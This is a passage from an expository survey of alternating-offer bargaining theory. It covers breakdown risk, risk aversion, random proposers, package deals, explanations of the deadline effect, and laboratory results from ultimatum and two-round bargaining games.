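The chance of reaching round 5 is 10.5 percent. The last offer accounts for only 2.1 of the first proposer's 74.5, and nearly all the rest comes from the steep losses that a refusal in round 1 would cause.

Berninghaus and colleagues note in a footnote that later agreements can be less efficient even if the pie grows. A pie of 120 with a 0.5 chance of arriving is worth 60 on average, so two parties with 100 to divide now would still agree at once.

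If the risk of breakdown is the same after every refusal and a breakdown leaves both parties with nothing, the probability of continuing acts as a discount factor. If the parties also discount the future, the combined factor is the product of the two. With δ = 0.9 and a 0.9 chance of another round, the combined factor is 0.81, and the first proposer in a three-round game gets 1 − 0.81 + 0.6561 = 0.846, instead of 0.91 with discounting alone. According to Imai and Salonen, Gomes and colleagues use breakdown in place of discounting. In their game a proposer whose offer fails may drop out, and with only two parties that destroys the pie.

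### Walk-away payoffs when talks may break down

If the parties have something to fall back on when talks collapse, a responder's continuation value is

q × (payoff from the next round) + (1 − q) × (walk-away payoff)

where q is the probability that the next round takes place. The last mover's own walk-away payoff now matters as well. With pies of 100 and 80, a 0.9 chance of reaching round 2, and Ben as last mover, he would accept 72 in round 1 if a breakdown left him with nothing. If it left him with 30, he would hold out for 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75.

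Osborne works out the same case without a deadline. If α is the chance of breakdown after each refusal and b1 and b2 are the payoffs it would bring, the first proposer gets

(1 − b2 + (1 − α) × b1) / (2 − α)

With a breakdown risk of α = 0.1 and no walk-away payoffs, the first proposer's share is 0.526, the same as the Rubinstein share with δ = 0.9. If a breakdown would give the first proposer 0.2, the share rises to 0.621. As the risk approaches zero, each party gets its breakdown payoff plus half of what is left, so the first proposer would get 0.6 in this example.

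If the same 0.2 were a payoff for choosing to leave, it would change nothing, because a party ignores an option that is worse than continuing to bargain. When talks break down by chance, the party gets its fallback without choosing it, so even a poor fallback reduces what it expects to lose by refusing an offer.

### Risk aversion

All these calculations assume that the parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average amount of money they receive. A risk-neutral Ben treats a 0.9 chance of 50 as equal to 45 for certain. Most people would probably accept less than 45 to avoid the gamble.

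If the parties are risk-averse, the proposer matches the responder's expected satisfaction instead of expected money. For a party whose satisfaction is the square root of the money it gets, a 0.9 chance of some amount is worth the same as 81 percent (0.9²) of that amount for certain, and a 0.5 chance is worth only 25 percent. The table repeats the calculation for pies of 100, 80 and 60.

| Who is risk averse | What Ben leaves Anna in round 2 | Anna's first offer to Ben | Anna keeps |
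|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Ben | 30 | 40.5 | 59.5 |
| Anna | 15 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| Both | 15 | 52.7 | 47.3 |

Anna's risk aversion hurts her more than Ben's hurts him because she faces the larger gamble. This is true even though she is the last mover and the bargaining never goes past round 1.

A standard result in bargaining theory is that a party's risk aversion helps its opponent, but there are exceptions. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider deals that are gambles and could leave a party worse off than no deal. The more risk averse that party is, the better the terms it gets. For example, suppose the bicycle is untested and equally likely to be worth 350 or 250 to Anna. A risk-neutral Anna would pay up to 300 in the last round, but a risk-averse one might stop at 290, and Ben would have to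 lower his price. At 290, the lower price only compensates her for the risk, so she is no better off than if she had refused.

The standard result also depends on how one models attitudes to risk. Volij and Winter's *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (2002) replaces the usual theory with one that separates a person's attitude to risk from how much extra money matters to them. In that theory, risk aversion affects the bargain only if its outcome is random, which happens only when the players like risk.

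### A coin toss for the last offer

Suppose the pie is 1, δ is 0.9 and there are two rounds. Anna proposes first, and a fair coin decides who proposes in round 2. If Ben refuses in round 1, he has an even chance of getting everything or nothing in round 2, so he expects half the pie, worth 0.45 now. Anna offers him 0.45 and keeps 0.55. If Ben were certain to make the last offer, she would keep only 0.10.

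If Ben's chance of making the last offer is r, Anna keeps 1 − 0.9r, so her share falls by 0.9 percent of the pie for each percentage point added to r. This assumes that both parties agree on r.

In a longer game the coin toss almost removes the effect of the deadline. In this table the parties alternate proposals, starting with Anna, until the last round, when a coin toss decides who proposes.

| Rounds allowed | Anna keeps if the offers alternate to the end | Anna keeps if a coin decides the last proposer |
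|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.509 |

Half the pie is already close to the Rubinstein share of 0.526, so the calculation starts with only a small error to carry back.

The outcome also depends on when the parties learn the result of the coin toss. If they toss the coin before Anna's first offer, she can adjust her offer to the result. She keeps the whole pie if she wins and 0.10 if she loses, which averages 0.55, the same as before. If only Ben sees the result, after Anna's offer and before his reply, she can offer 0.90, which he will always accept, and keep 0.10. Or she can offer nothing, which he accepts if he has lost the toss and refuses if he has won. Offering nothing gives her 0.50 on average, so she does that, and half the time they settle a round late. The delay reduces the total they share by 0.05 on average, and Anna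 bears the whole loss.

Choosing the last proposer by coin toss also changes the role of walk-away payoffs. Suppose again that the pies are 100 and 80, and that Anna has a walk-away payoff of 30. In round 2 she gets 80 if she proposes and 30 if Ben does, or 55 on average. Ben expects 25, so she offers him 25 in round 1 and keeps 75. Without the walk-away payoff she would keep 60, so it adds 15 to her share, half its amount. A walk-away payoff for Ben would now also count at half its amount, because half the time Anna would propose last and have to leave him that much.

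### Drawing the proposer in every round

Now suppose the proposer is drawn at random in every round, including the first. Party i proposes with probability q and the other party, j, with probability 1 − q. Before the first draw, i's expected share is q for any number of rounds and any common discount factor.

The proof works backward from the last round.

1. In the last round, whoever proposes takes the whole pie. Party i therefore expects q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q.
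2. Suppose i expects a share q of the next round's pie, and so j expects 1 − q.
3. If i proposes in the current round, it has to offer j δ(1 − q), so it keeps 1 − δ(1 − q). If j proposes, it has to offer i δq.
4. Before the draw, i therefore expects q × [1 − δ(1 − q)] + (1 − q) × δq. The two terms in δ cancel and leave q.
5. The result holds in the last round, and if it holds in any round it holds in the one before. It therefore holds in round 1.

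The terms cancel because, before the proposer is chosen, the amount i expects to pay j as proposer equals the amount i expects to receive from j as responder. The proof also doesn't require the pie to shrink at a constant rate. If the pie is 100, then 95, then 40, a party with an even chance of proposing in each round still expects 50.

Once chance has picked the first proposer, that party gets somewhat more than its expected share. With q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.55 and the responder 0.45, whether there are two rounds or two hundred. The proposer has only this small gain from making the current offer, and neither party has the large advantage of a known last mover.

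If the parties are not equally patient, the terms no longer cancel. In a two-round game i expects

q + q(1 − q)(δi − δj)

so with a fair coin and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 the more patient party expects 0.6.

Walk-away payoffs also move the expected share away from q, but the effect fades as more rounds remain. In Imai and Salonen's game, which has a fair coin in every round, each party's expected share in the last round is its walk-away payoff plus half of what remains. The difference between the expected share and one half is multiplied by δ for each additional round before the deadline. If Anna's walk-away payoff is 0.3 of the last pie and Ben has none, she expects 0.65 in the last round. With δ = 0.9, she expects 0.55 ten rounds earlier.

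Risk aversion matters here even without discounting (δ = 1). Suppose a fair coin picks the proposer in each round, Ben is risk neutral and Anna's satisfaction is the square root of her money. In the last round each player has an even chance of everything or nothing, which is worth the same as a certain 0.25 to Anna and a certain 0.5 to Ben. One round earlier, Anna would therefore offer Ben 0.5 and keep 0.5, while Ben would offer her 0.25 and keep 0.75. Anna values this less extreme gamble at 0.364. Another round back, she would get 0.375 as proposer and 0.364 as responder. With more rounds, her share settles at about 0.37.

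This limit is the Raiffa solution, which Howard Raiffa proposed as a way of settling disputes. Each party starts by demanding its best possible outcome, the average of the two demands sets a minimum payoff for each, and they repeat the process until nothing is left to gain. Imai and Salonen credit Myerson with showing that the random-proposer game leads to this solution when delay doesn't reduce payoffs.

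### Several issues under one deadline

Most negotiations cover more than price. Fatima and colleagues study two parties who divide several pies at once, and call this a package deal. Each offer divides every pie, and the responder must accept or reject it as a whole. A party's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each pie, and the two parties may value the pies differently.

In the last round this makes no difference, and the last mover takes every pie. In earlier rounds, a proposer still has to give the responder its continuation value, but can now choose how to make up that value. The proposer does best by first giving up whatever reduces its own payoff least for each unit of value the responder gains.

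One of their examples has two pies, two rounds and a discount factor of 0.5. Suppose the pies are a cellar of wine and a field, which Anna and Ben are dividing. The whole cellar is worth 1 to Anna and 2 to Ben, and the whole field 2 to Anna and 1 to Ben. Anna makes the first offer and Ben makes the last.

- In round 2 Ben would take everything. After the delay it would be worth half of 3, or 1.5, so he will refuse any package worth less than that.
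- In round 1 Anna can give him wine, which costs her 0.5 for each unit of value he gains, or land, which costs her 2.
- She gives him three quarters of the wine, worth exactly 1.5 to him. She keeps a quarter of the wine and the whole field, worth 2.25 to her.

If they bargained over the wine and the field separately, they would split each one evenly and get 1.5 apiece. Trading one for the other creates an extra 0.75, and Anna gets all of it because she makes the offer they agree on. If Ben opens and Anna is the last mover, the payoffs switch, and he gets 2.25 to her 1.5.

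The party who opens does better than the last mover here only because the parties are so impatient. If δ is 0.9, Ben can expect 2.7 by waiting, so Anna has to give him all the wine and 70 percent of the field. This leaves her a payoff of 0.6, which is still twice the 0.3 she would get without the trade.

With a third round, both parties gain from trading. Anna becomes the last mover, but Ben makes the offer in round 2 and would keep the gains from trade there, so Anna has to offer him more in round 1. With δ at 0.5 again, the package gives Anna 2.44 and Ben 1.125, compared with 2.25 and 0.75 from bargaining separately.

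The order of trading depends only on relative values, so the parties can find the first offer quickly even with many issues. The proposer ranks the pies by the ratio of its own value to the responder's and gives them away, starting with the lowest ratio, until the responder has enough to accept. If the ratios are all equal, trading gains nothing, and several packages are equally good for the proposer.

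Fatima and colleagues prove that a package deal leaves neither party worse off than negotiating the issues in separate talks, whether those talks run side by side or one after another. Separate talks prevent trades between issues, and talks that run one after another also lose value to delay, because the parties settle the second group of issues only in round 2, the third in round 3, and so on. When Anna opens a two-round negotiation, Ben, who moves last, gets the same from a package deal as from separate talks held side by side. In an example with three issues, the package raises Anna's payoff from 3.75 to 5.125 and leaves Ben's at 0.875, so the last mover has no reason to ask for a package or to refuse one.

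## When the parties compete to make the last offer

In the basic game, the order of offers is fixed in advance and the parties agree in round 1. Most real negotiations have no fixed order, so either party can hold back an offer in the hope of making the last one. Many deals come only at the last moment, a pattern economists call the deadline effect.

### The evidence for late deals

*Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) gives examples from American politics. One is the 2011 agreement to raise the federal debt ceiling, which the two parties' leaders reached on July 31, three days before the Treasury would have defaulted.

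Most of the laboratory evidence comes from experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes the usual rules. Two people at separate computers divided 100 lottery tickets, and each person's share determined their chance of winning a cash prize. Either could send messages, make a binding proposal or accept the other's latest proposal at any time. If they had not agreed when the clock on the screen ran out, neither got any tickets.

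Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that deals in such experiments bunch near the deadline. According to Gneezy and colleagues, the terms of the deals vary far more with the bargaining conditions than this bunching does.

Late deals in this kind of experiment are consistent with backward induction. Players lost nothing by waiting as long as they agreed before the deadline, and with a discount factor δ of 1 the basic game allows agreement in any round. Failures to agree are harder to explain. Crawford reports that between 8 and 33 percent of pairs reached no deal, although both players knew what was being divided and what the other wanted.

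Outside the laboratory, waiting is often expensive. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) cites a study of malpractice insurance cases that took 1.7 years on average to settle, and a dispute in which Princeton University spent over 40 million dollars on legal defence before settling. A good theory has to explain why people pay to wait, and why some miss the deadline altogether.

### Offers that may arrive too late

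Suppose Anna and Ben have ten minutes to divide 100, and neither loses anything by waiting. It is Anna's turn to make an offer, and she can take as long as she likes. If messages arrive instantly, she waits until the last second and then asks for everything. Ben has no time to make a counteroffer, so Anna has made herself the last mover.

In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, Ma and Manove (1993) add a random delay between when an offer is sent and when it arrives. Every delay up to some maximum is equally likely, so Anna can no longer count on a last-second offer arriving in time.

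Suppose the longest delay is one minute. Let V(s) be the share of the pie that a party expects when it gets the turn with s minutes left. An offer sent at that point arrives in time with probability s. If Ben receives it and refuses, he gets the turn with at most s minutes left, so he will accept V(s). Anna offers him that and keeps the rest if the offer arrives:

V(s) = s × (1 − V(s)), so V(s) = s / (1 + s)

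With half a minute left, V(s) is one third. Anna offers Ben a third of the pie, and her offer has an even chance of arriving. Her expected share is half of the remaining two thirds, which is also a third.

This formula holds only for the last 45 seconds or so. With more time left, Anna would have to give up too much to make an offer that Ben would accept whenever it arrived, so she offers him 43, which is V(s) at 45 seconds. He accepts if the offer arrives with less than 45 seconds left. If it arrives earlier, he refuses and sends a counteroffer.

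Anna does best to wait nine minutes and send her offer with one minute left, because an earlier offer would be more likely to reach Ben while he still had time for a good counteroffer. Ben accepts her offer about three times in four. Including the cases where he makes a counteroffer, Anna gets 52 on average and Ben 44. The remaining 4 is the average loss from the 3.5 percent of negotiations that miss the deadline.

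In Ma and Manove's equilibrium, too, the parties stall early on, make and refuse offers later, and either reach a deal late or miss the deadline. The expected division is close to even because Anna's offer is an ultimatum only if Ben has no time to counter it, and an offer sent that late will probably not reach him before the deadline.

Gneezy and colleagues used a "reverse ultimatum game" with 25 tokens to test whether people use a deadline to issue ultimatums. After each refusal, the proposer had to make a better offer or end the game with nothing for either player. Without a deadline, the responder can refuse until only one token is left for the proposer. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token. In some versions, the proposer could turn to another responder if talks with the first failed.

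| Version | Equilibrium offer to the responder | Average accepted offer |
|---|---|---|
| One responder, no deadline | 24 | 13.3 |
| One responder, three minutes | 1 | 11.5 |
| One responder, one minute | 1 | 10.5 |
| Two responders, no deadline | 23 | 10.6 |
| Two responders, three minutes | 1 | 8.5 |

Players reached agreements near the deadline, and the deadline moved the division in the predicted direction. But with one responder it gave the proposer only two or three extra tokens, whereas the theory predicts 23.

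### When both sides expect to be stronger at the end

The parties in Ma and Manove's model agree on the odds. In Yildiz's model, chance picks the proposer in each round, as in the random-proposer game, but each party has its own estimate of the odds. The chance of proposing represents bargaining strength generally, such as the weight of the evidence in a lawsuit.

Suppose there are two rounds, and whoever proposes in the last round takes the whole pie. Anna believes her chance of proposing in that round is q1, and Ben believes his is q2.

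1. By waiting, Anna expects a share q1 of the last pie, worth δ × q1 now.
2. Ben expects δ × q2.
3. An agreement now must give each of them at least that much, and there is only one pie to divide.

They therefore wait if

δ(q1 + q2) > 1

If both parties estimate the odds correctly, q1 and q2 add up to 1, and the condition fails with any discounting. Suppose instead that each puts their own chance of making the last offer at 0.8 and δ is 0.9. Each then expects 0.72 from waiting, for a total of 1.44. If Anna proposes in round 1, she would have to give Ben 0.72 and keep 0.28, so she prefers to wait. In round 2 one of them takes everything and the other gets nothing.

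With more rounds, the exponent on δ is the number of rounds the parties would have to wait. The next table assumes that each party puts its own chance at 0.8 in every round.

| Rounds allowed | Combined value of waiting for the last round | Result | Share of the pie lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | Deal in round 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.30 | Deal in round 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 1.17 | Deal in round 4 | 27% |
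| 5 | 1.05 | Deal in round 5 | 34% |
| 6 | 0.94 | Deal in round 1 | 0 |

With a sixth round, the parties would lose more by waiting than even they expect to gain, so the round 1 proposer offers 47 and keeps 53. The same happens with seven rounds or seventy. Once both expect a nearly even deal in the next round, making the offer in that round brings little advantage, so it matters little if they overestimate their chances of making it. Yildiz proves a general version of this: parties who stay optimistic for long enough agree immediately. Optimism therefore explains delay only when combined with something like a nearby deadline, which makes one particular round very valuable.

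The two estimates can add up to at most 2, so the parties never wait through a loss of more than half the pie. They can still lose a lot by their own estimates. In the five-round game, each expects 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.52 from waiting until the end, but would value a contract that gave the whole pie to whoever proposes in round 2 at 0.72. They cannot sign such a contract because the rules only let them propose divisions of the pie. Both also know from the start that they will wait until the last round, whereas in models where delay comes from hidden information, it is usually only a possibility.

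A "nearby" deadline can be years away. In Yildiz (2004), *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, the parties can make offers as often as they like, and whether they wait for the deadline depends on the calendar time until it arrives. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year and a one-year deadline, they wait if their estimates of their own chances of making the last offer add up to at least about 1.05, for example if each party puts its chance at 53 percent. If each puts it at 80 percent, they wait for any deadline up to nine years away.

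### Making the deadline uncertain

Yildiz's remedy is a deadline that nobody can predict exactly. In one example, a market closes sometime between 4:50 and 5:10 instead of at 5:00. Suppose Anna and Ben can make one offer a minute from 4:50, the market is equally likely to close after any of the twenty offers, and each still puts their own chance of proposing at 0.8.

If the market is still open for the twentieth offer, the parties' expected shares add up to 1.6 pies. At the nineteenth offer there is an even chance that the market will close before the next one, so waiting is worth only 0.8 pies to them combined. That is less than the one pie they can divide now, so they agree. They also agree at each earlier offer back to 4:50. When many offers probably remain, refusing puts only a small part of the pie at risk, so the proposer can claim only a little extra and optimism about being the proposer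 has little effect.

At 4:50 the shares they expect add up to about 1.02 pies, so before then they will wait only if they would lose less than about 2 percent of the pie by waiting. With a firm deadline they would have accepted a loss of 37 percent. If they could make an offer every second, the most they would accept losing would be about 0.03 percent. Yildiz proves that as offers become more frequent, the parties agree almost at once, provided either that they are never pessimistic or that their optimism changes smoothly over time.

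A union and an employer could apply this by letting their contract expire when inflation passes some threshold instead of on a fixed date. The event has to be outside both parties' control, because a party that could time it would in effect decide when the last offer came.

The argument assumes that the proposer in one minute is no more likely to propose in the next. Simsek and Yildiz object that bargaining power lasts in practice. If one party is sure to make every offer from 4:50 until the market closes, it can take nearly the whole pie, whenever the close comes. If each party thinks it has a 0.8 chance of being the one with this power, each expects nearly 0.8 of the pie, and they wait for 4:50 much as they would for a fixed deadline. In Simsek and Yildiz's model, where power changes only with important events, the deadline effect persists even when the deadline is random. It is stronger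 when the date is less uncertain and power lasts longer.

Power can also be a matter of degree in this model, so the final deal can be 60–40 instead of all or nothing. Suppose that each party's power will stay constant from some date on, and each expects to have three quarters of the total power. If a dollar on that date is worth more than two thirds of a dollar now, each party expects to get more than half of the total value by waiting, because 2/3 × 3/4 is one half. An immediate deal cannot give both of them more than half, so they wait.

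Elections fix political power for years, so the model predicts gridlock before them as well. Simsek and Yildiz cite a count of important laws passed by the US Congress between 1947 and 1990. Congress passed 25 percent fewer of these laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. Optimism could explain the difference, but they acknowledge that politicians may also avoid a deal because of how it would look to voters.

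### When a refused offer sets a minimum

A union leader who has turned down a 4 percent raise can hardly accept 3 percent a month later. *Deadline effects and inefficient delay in bargaining with endogenous commitment* (Fershtman and Seidmann, 1993) studies parties who can never accept less than an offer they have already refused. If δ is close enough to 1, they delay agreement until the deadline.

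Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing 100 over two rounds. Anna proposes first, a fair coin picks the proposer in round 2, and δ is 0.9. Without the rule, waiting is worth 45 to Ben, so Anna offers him 45 and keeps 55. With the rule, refusing 45 guarantees Ben at least 45 in round 2. He gets all 100 if he wins the toss and 45 if he loses, which is worth 0.9 × (50 + 22.5) ≈ 65 now, so he refuses.

Raising the offer also raises what he gets by refusing it. The smallest offer x that he accepts solves

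x = 0.9 × (50 + x/2)

which gives 82. Anna would keep only 18, whereas by offering nothing and waiting for the coin toss she expects 45. She therefore makes an offer that she knows he will refuse. Each of them expects 45, and a tenth of the pie is lost. In this two-round game the delay happens whenever δ is above 0.76. If δ is 0.7, Ben accepts 54, and Anna would rather keep 46 than wait for 35.

The rule lets Ben hold out for more, but it also makes generous offers dangerous for Anna, so she doesn't make them. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2007) argue more generally that commitment affects bargaining power and can waste part of the gains.

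### Deadlines that the other side cannot see

So far the parties have shared one deadline, which both know. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) give each party its own deadline, which the other cannot see, and let both make and accept offers at any time. In the only equilibrium outcome, they wait until the earlier of the two deadlines, when the party who faces it concedes everything to the other.

The parties cannot settle on an even split at the start. Suppose each party's deadline is equally likely to be any moment in the next hour, and waiting costs nothing. Suppose also that anyone whose deadline falls within the first 40 minutes accepts half, and everyone else holds out. Anna's deadline is 39 minutes away. If Ben's is within 40 minutes, he would accept half, but by holding out she will almost certainly outlast him and get the whole pie. If his deadline is later, he will refuse whatever she does.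 So Anna does better to hold out too. The same reasoning then applies to someone with 38 minutes, and so on down to zero.

Offering a split is therefore a sign of an early deadline, and the other party should refuse and wait. Sandholm and Vulkan find that impatience and risk aversion do not change this outcome in most cases. Anna gains here by being able to wait longer, rather than by proposing in the last round, as in the basic game, so a negotiator with a distant deadline would like to prove that it is distant.

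In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016), neither bargainer knows whether the other is stubborn. A few bargainers will never take less than a fixed demand, and ordinary bargainers imitate them. Nobody knows exactly when the deadline will arrive, so the imitators hold out and risk losing the deal.

### Commitments before each round

The last mover's advantage depends on the responder being free to accept a very small offer. In Miettinen and Perea's model, both parties can give up that freedom before each round by committing to a minimum share for that round only. A company might do this by giving its delegates new instructions before each session.

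In the last round of the bicycle negotiation, Anna proposes and the pie is worth 64 in first-round money. If Ben has committed to refusing anything less than all of it, Anna gets nothing whether or not she meets his demand, and in equilibrium she gives him everything. She makes no commitment of her own because it would cost a little and gain her nothing, as the proposer can already choose what to keep.

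The same reversal happens in every round. If making a commitment costs almost nothing:

- Round 3: Ben commits to the whole 64.
- Round 2: Ben proposes and can get 64 by waiting, so Anna commits to the other 16.
- Round 1: Anna proposes and can get 16 by waiting, so Ben commits to 84.

Anna gets 16 and Ben 84, the reverse of the basic game. Repeating the same steps over many rounds produces the reversed Rubinstein shares. The party who gives the final yes or no now has the advantage that the last mover used to have. The parties still agree at once, so the model doesn't explain why people wait for the deadline.

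The reversal depends on both parties knowing who will propose and on commitments lapsing after each round. If Ben might turn out to be the proposer, Anna would want a commitment of her own. Miettinen and Perea contrast their result with earlier models by Tore Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which commitments last longer. In those models, both parties try to commit and their demands clash, so they delay or fail to reach a deal.

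### A responder who has lost track of the date

A responder who doesn't know that an offer is the last one can sensibly refuse it. Wittbrodt (2025) models this in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, where the responder cannot tell which round it is and does not remember earlier offers. Wittbrodt's example is an organisation whose lawyers change during a case and do not brief each other.

In the basic version one party makes every offer and can choose only between a greedy offer, which leaves the responder a quarter of the pie, and an even split. A responder who knew the date would take the greedy offer in the last round, and so in every round. Without that knowledge, there are three kinds of equilibrium if the parties are patient enough:

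- The proposer always makes the greedy offer, and the responder accepts it.
- The proposer always offers an even split, because the responder would refuse a greedy offer in the belief that it was still early.
- The proposer makes greedy offers until the last round and then chooses at random between greedy and even, while the responder accepts a greedy offer two times in three.

The two-thirds figure comes from the last round. The proposer is willing to choose at random only if both offers are worth the same on average. An even split gives 1/2 for certain, and a greedy offer gives 3/4 with probability p, so p must be 2/3.

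With two rounds and a discount factor δ of 0.9, the proposer makes a greedy last offer 53 percent of the time. Two thirds of negotiations end in round 1, 27 percent in round 2, and 6 percent fail. More patience raises the failure rate because the responder has less to lose by refusing. The proposer then has to make fewer fair offers at the end to keep the responder willing to accept.

Wittbrodt presents this as an explanation of last-minute deals, but it fits them only loosely, because most deals in this equilibrium come in round 1, however many rounds there are. The chance that a negotiation still going will settle does rise at the end, from 67 percent in round 1 to 82 percent in round 2 in this example.

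The result also depends on which offers are available. If the proposer can offer any share and δ is below 1, delay disappears, because the proposer can always slightly reduce an offer that the responder would accept. Wittbrodt therefore needs gaps between the possible offers to get delay in an equilibrium where the proposer ignores past offers. The gaps can be as small as a cent if the parties are patient. A smallest coin has a similar effect in Rubinstein's game.

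### Telling the explanations apart

| What differs from the basic game | When the parties agree | Who gets what | Can the deal fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Round 1 | The shares from backward induction | No |
| Offers arrive after a random delay | Near the deadline | Close to even on average | Yes |
| Both overestimate their final strength | At a nearby deadline, otherwise at once | The party who is stronger at the end gets more, perhaps everything | No |
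| A refused offer sets a minimum | At the deadline, if patient | In the two-round example, the winner of the coin toss takes all | No |
| Each deadline is private | At the earlier deadline | Everything to the party with the later deadline | No |
| Parties commit before each round | Round 1 | Roles reversed from the basic game | No |
| The responder does not know the date | Mostly round 1, sometimes later | Even, or three quarters to the proposer | Yes |

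Some of these explanations don't fit how players behaved in the lottery-ticket experiments. Both players saw the same clock, so private deadlines and lost dates cannot explain why they waited. When neither player knew the other's prize, almost all pairs that agreed split the tickets evenly, which does not fit any model where the strongest party at the end takes everything. Random arrival times fit the late deals, the even splits and the failures, but they don't explain why failures varied so much with what the players knew. Crawford reports that failures were most common when both players knew enough to appeal to more than one fair division, such as equal tickets or equal expected winnings, or when they were unsure what the other knew. That looks more like trouble agreeing on a standard of fairness than competition to make the last offer.

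Real disputes are harder to sort, since a lawsuit can involve optimism, private deadlines and stubbornness all at once. The timing of deals alone will not separate them, because several models predict a rush at the end. Other records would help:

- Each side's private forecast of its share, written down before the talks. If optimism causes the delay, the forecasts should add up to well over the whole pie, and the pairs with the largest totals should wait longest.
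- The offers themselves. Random arrival times predict silence followed by a flurry of offers and refusals, some of them too late. If refused offers set a minimum, early offers should be too low to be worth accepting, and nobody should later take less than they turned down.
- The parties' own time limits. If these are private and decisive, the side with less time should concede nearly everything, whatever the interest rate.

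Yildiz suggests a more direct test: make the deadline random and see whether the rush disappears. It should disappear if optimism is the cause and bargaining power shifts quickly. It may well remain if power lasts, or if parties wait because a late offer leaves no time for a reply. In Ma and Manove's model, a late offer already risks not getting through, so a random deadline adds little. An experimenter could separate these cases by varying, one at a time, how sharp the deadline is, how reliably messages arrive, and how likely the current proposer is to propose again.

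## What people did in laboratory games with a fixed last round

In a laboratory, experimenters can fix the order of the offers, the last round and the size of every pie, and tell both players all of this in advance, so the calculation gives an exact prediction. Researchers have tested it since 1982, and for years they drew opposite lessons from the results, which Zwick and Mak call "apparently disparate conclusions" in *Gaming with Fairness*. The conclusions look less disparate when the games are grouped by their number of rounds and by how unequal the predicted division was.

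### One round

The ultimatum game tests the last round by itself. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced it in a 1982 experiment with pies of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, the 21 proposers offered 37 percent of the pie on average. Seven of them offered exactly half, and nobody offered one mark or less, although the predicted offer was the smallest coin.

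A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32 percent and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of the 21 offers. With experience, proposers moved a little closer to the prediction but remained far from it.

The same 1982 paper contains a second game, in which people played much closer to the prediction than they did in the ultimatum game (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014, *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*). One player sorts five black chips and nine white ones into two piles, and the other player chooses a pile. Every chip is worth 2 to the divider. To the chooser, a black chip is worth 2 and a white one 1. The divider does best to separate the colours, because the chooser then prefers the black pile, worth 10, to the white pile, worth 9, and the divider gets 18. A resentful chooser could take the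 white pile instead, and would then lose 1 while the divider lost 8. People may have played closer to the prediction in this game because they have to do some arithmetic before they notice that the division is unequal.

Later experiments have confirmed the one-round result many times. Falk pools 875 observations from several studies, in which 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the pie and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. A newer and much larger dataset covers about 10,500 ultimatum games that students in ten countries and regions played on a single teaching platform, mostly without money at stake. The most common offer was again half. Students in introductory economics classes offered about 40 percent on average. Students in game theory classes, who are the most likely to know the calculation, offered over 5 percentage points less, which is still far more than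 one coin.

Responders in the classroom games also treated an exactly even split differently from offers just below it. In games played only once, the acceptance rate jumped by 16 percentage points when the offer reached 50 percent. Responders took 7 seconds on average to answer an offer of 50 percent and nearly 11 seconds to answer one of 49 percent.

In Falk's list of games in small-scale societies, the average offer ranges from 26 percent of the pie among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent in Lamalera, Indonesia. The Tsimané of Bolivia refused none of 70 offers, as the theory predicts, yet proposers there offered 37 percent on average.

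### Two rounds

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton doubted that people would behave in the same way if the responder could make a counteroffer. They had replicated the one-round result, which they mention only in a footnote to their 1985 paper. In their two-round game the pie was 100 pence in round 1 and 25 in round 2, so the opener should offer about 25.

In the first play, the most common offer was 50 pence, and responders refused 15 percent of the offers. When the responders then played as openers, their most common offer was 25 pence. Binmore and his co-authors concluded that game theory might still help predict how people bargain, despite its failure in the one-round game.

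Falk gives several reasons for caution. The instructions urged the players, in capital letters, to do the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. Taking both roles also made a lopsided division fairer over the two games together. The second game had no responders, although the openers did not know this, so it shows what experienced players asked for but not whether anyone would have agreed to it.

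The predicted division was also fairly moderate, at 75 to 25. Güth and Tietz (1988), in *Ultimatum Bargaining for a Shrinking Cake*, suspected that this explained the success. They kept the two rounds and the second play with reversed roles, but raised the pies to 5, 15 and 35 marks. They also made the predictions extreme by setting the second pie at 10 percent of the first in one game and 90 percent in the other.

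| Second pie, as a share of the first | Predicted offer | Average offer, first play | Average offer, second play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 24% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 41% |

In theory, the last mover should get nine times as much in the second game as in the first, but openers offered only about a quarter more. Even when the other party had nearly all the bargaining power, openers tried to keep more than half. In the first game, experience moved offers away from the prediction and towards an even split. Güth and Tietz concluded that the theoretical solution had "nearly no predictive power".

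Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, gave their players more practice and varied each side's patience separately. In their two-round games, as Falk describes them, each player bargained over 30 dollars ten times, always in the same role and each time with a new opponent. The experimenters paid out one of the ten games, chosen at random. The predicted offer depends only on the second player's discount factor.

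| Opener's discount factor | Second player's discount factor | Predicted offer | Actual offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | $12 | Moved towards $12 with practice |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $12 | About $15 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $18 | Below $15, except in the last play |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | $18 | Slightly lower still |

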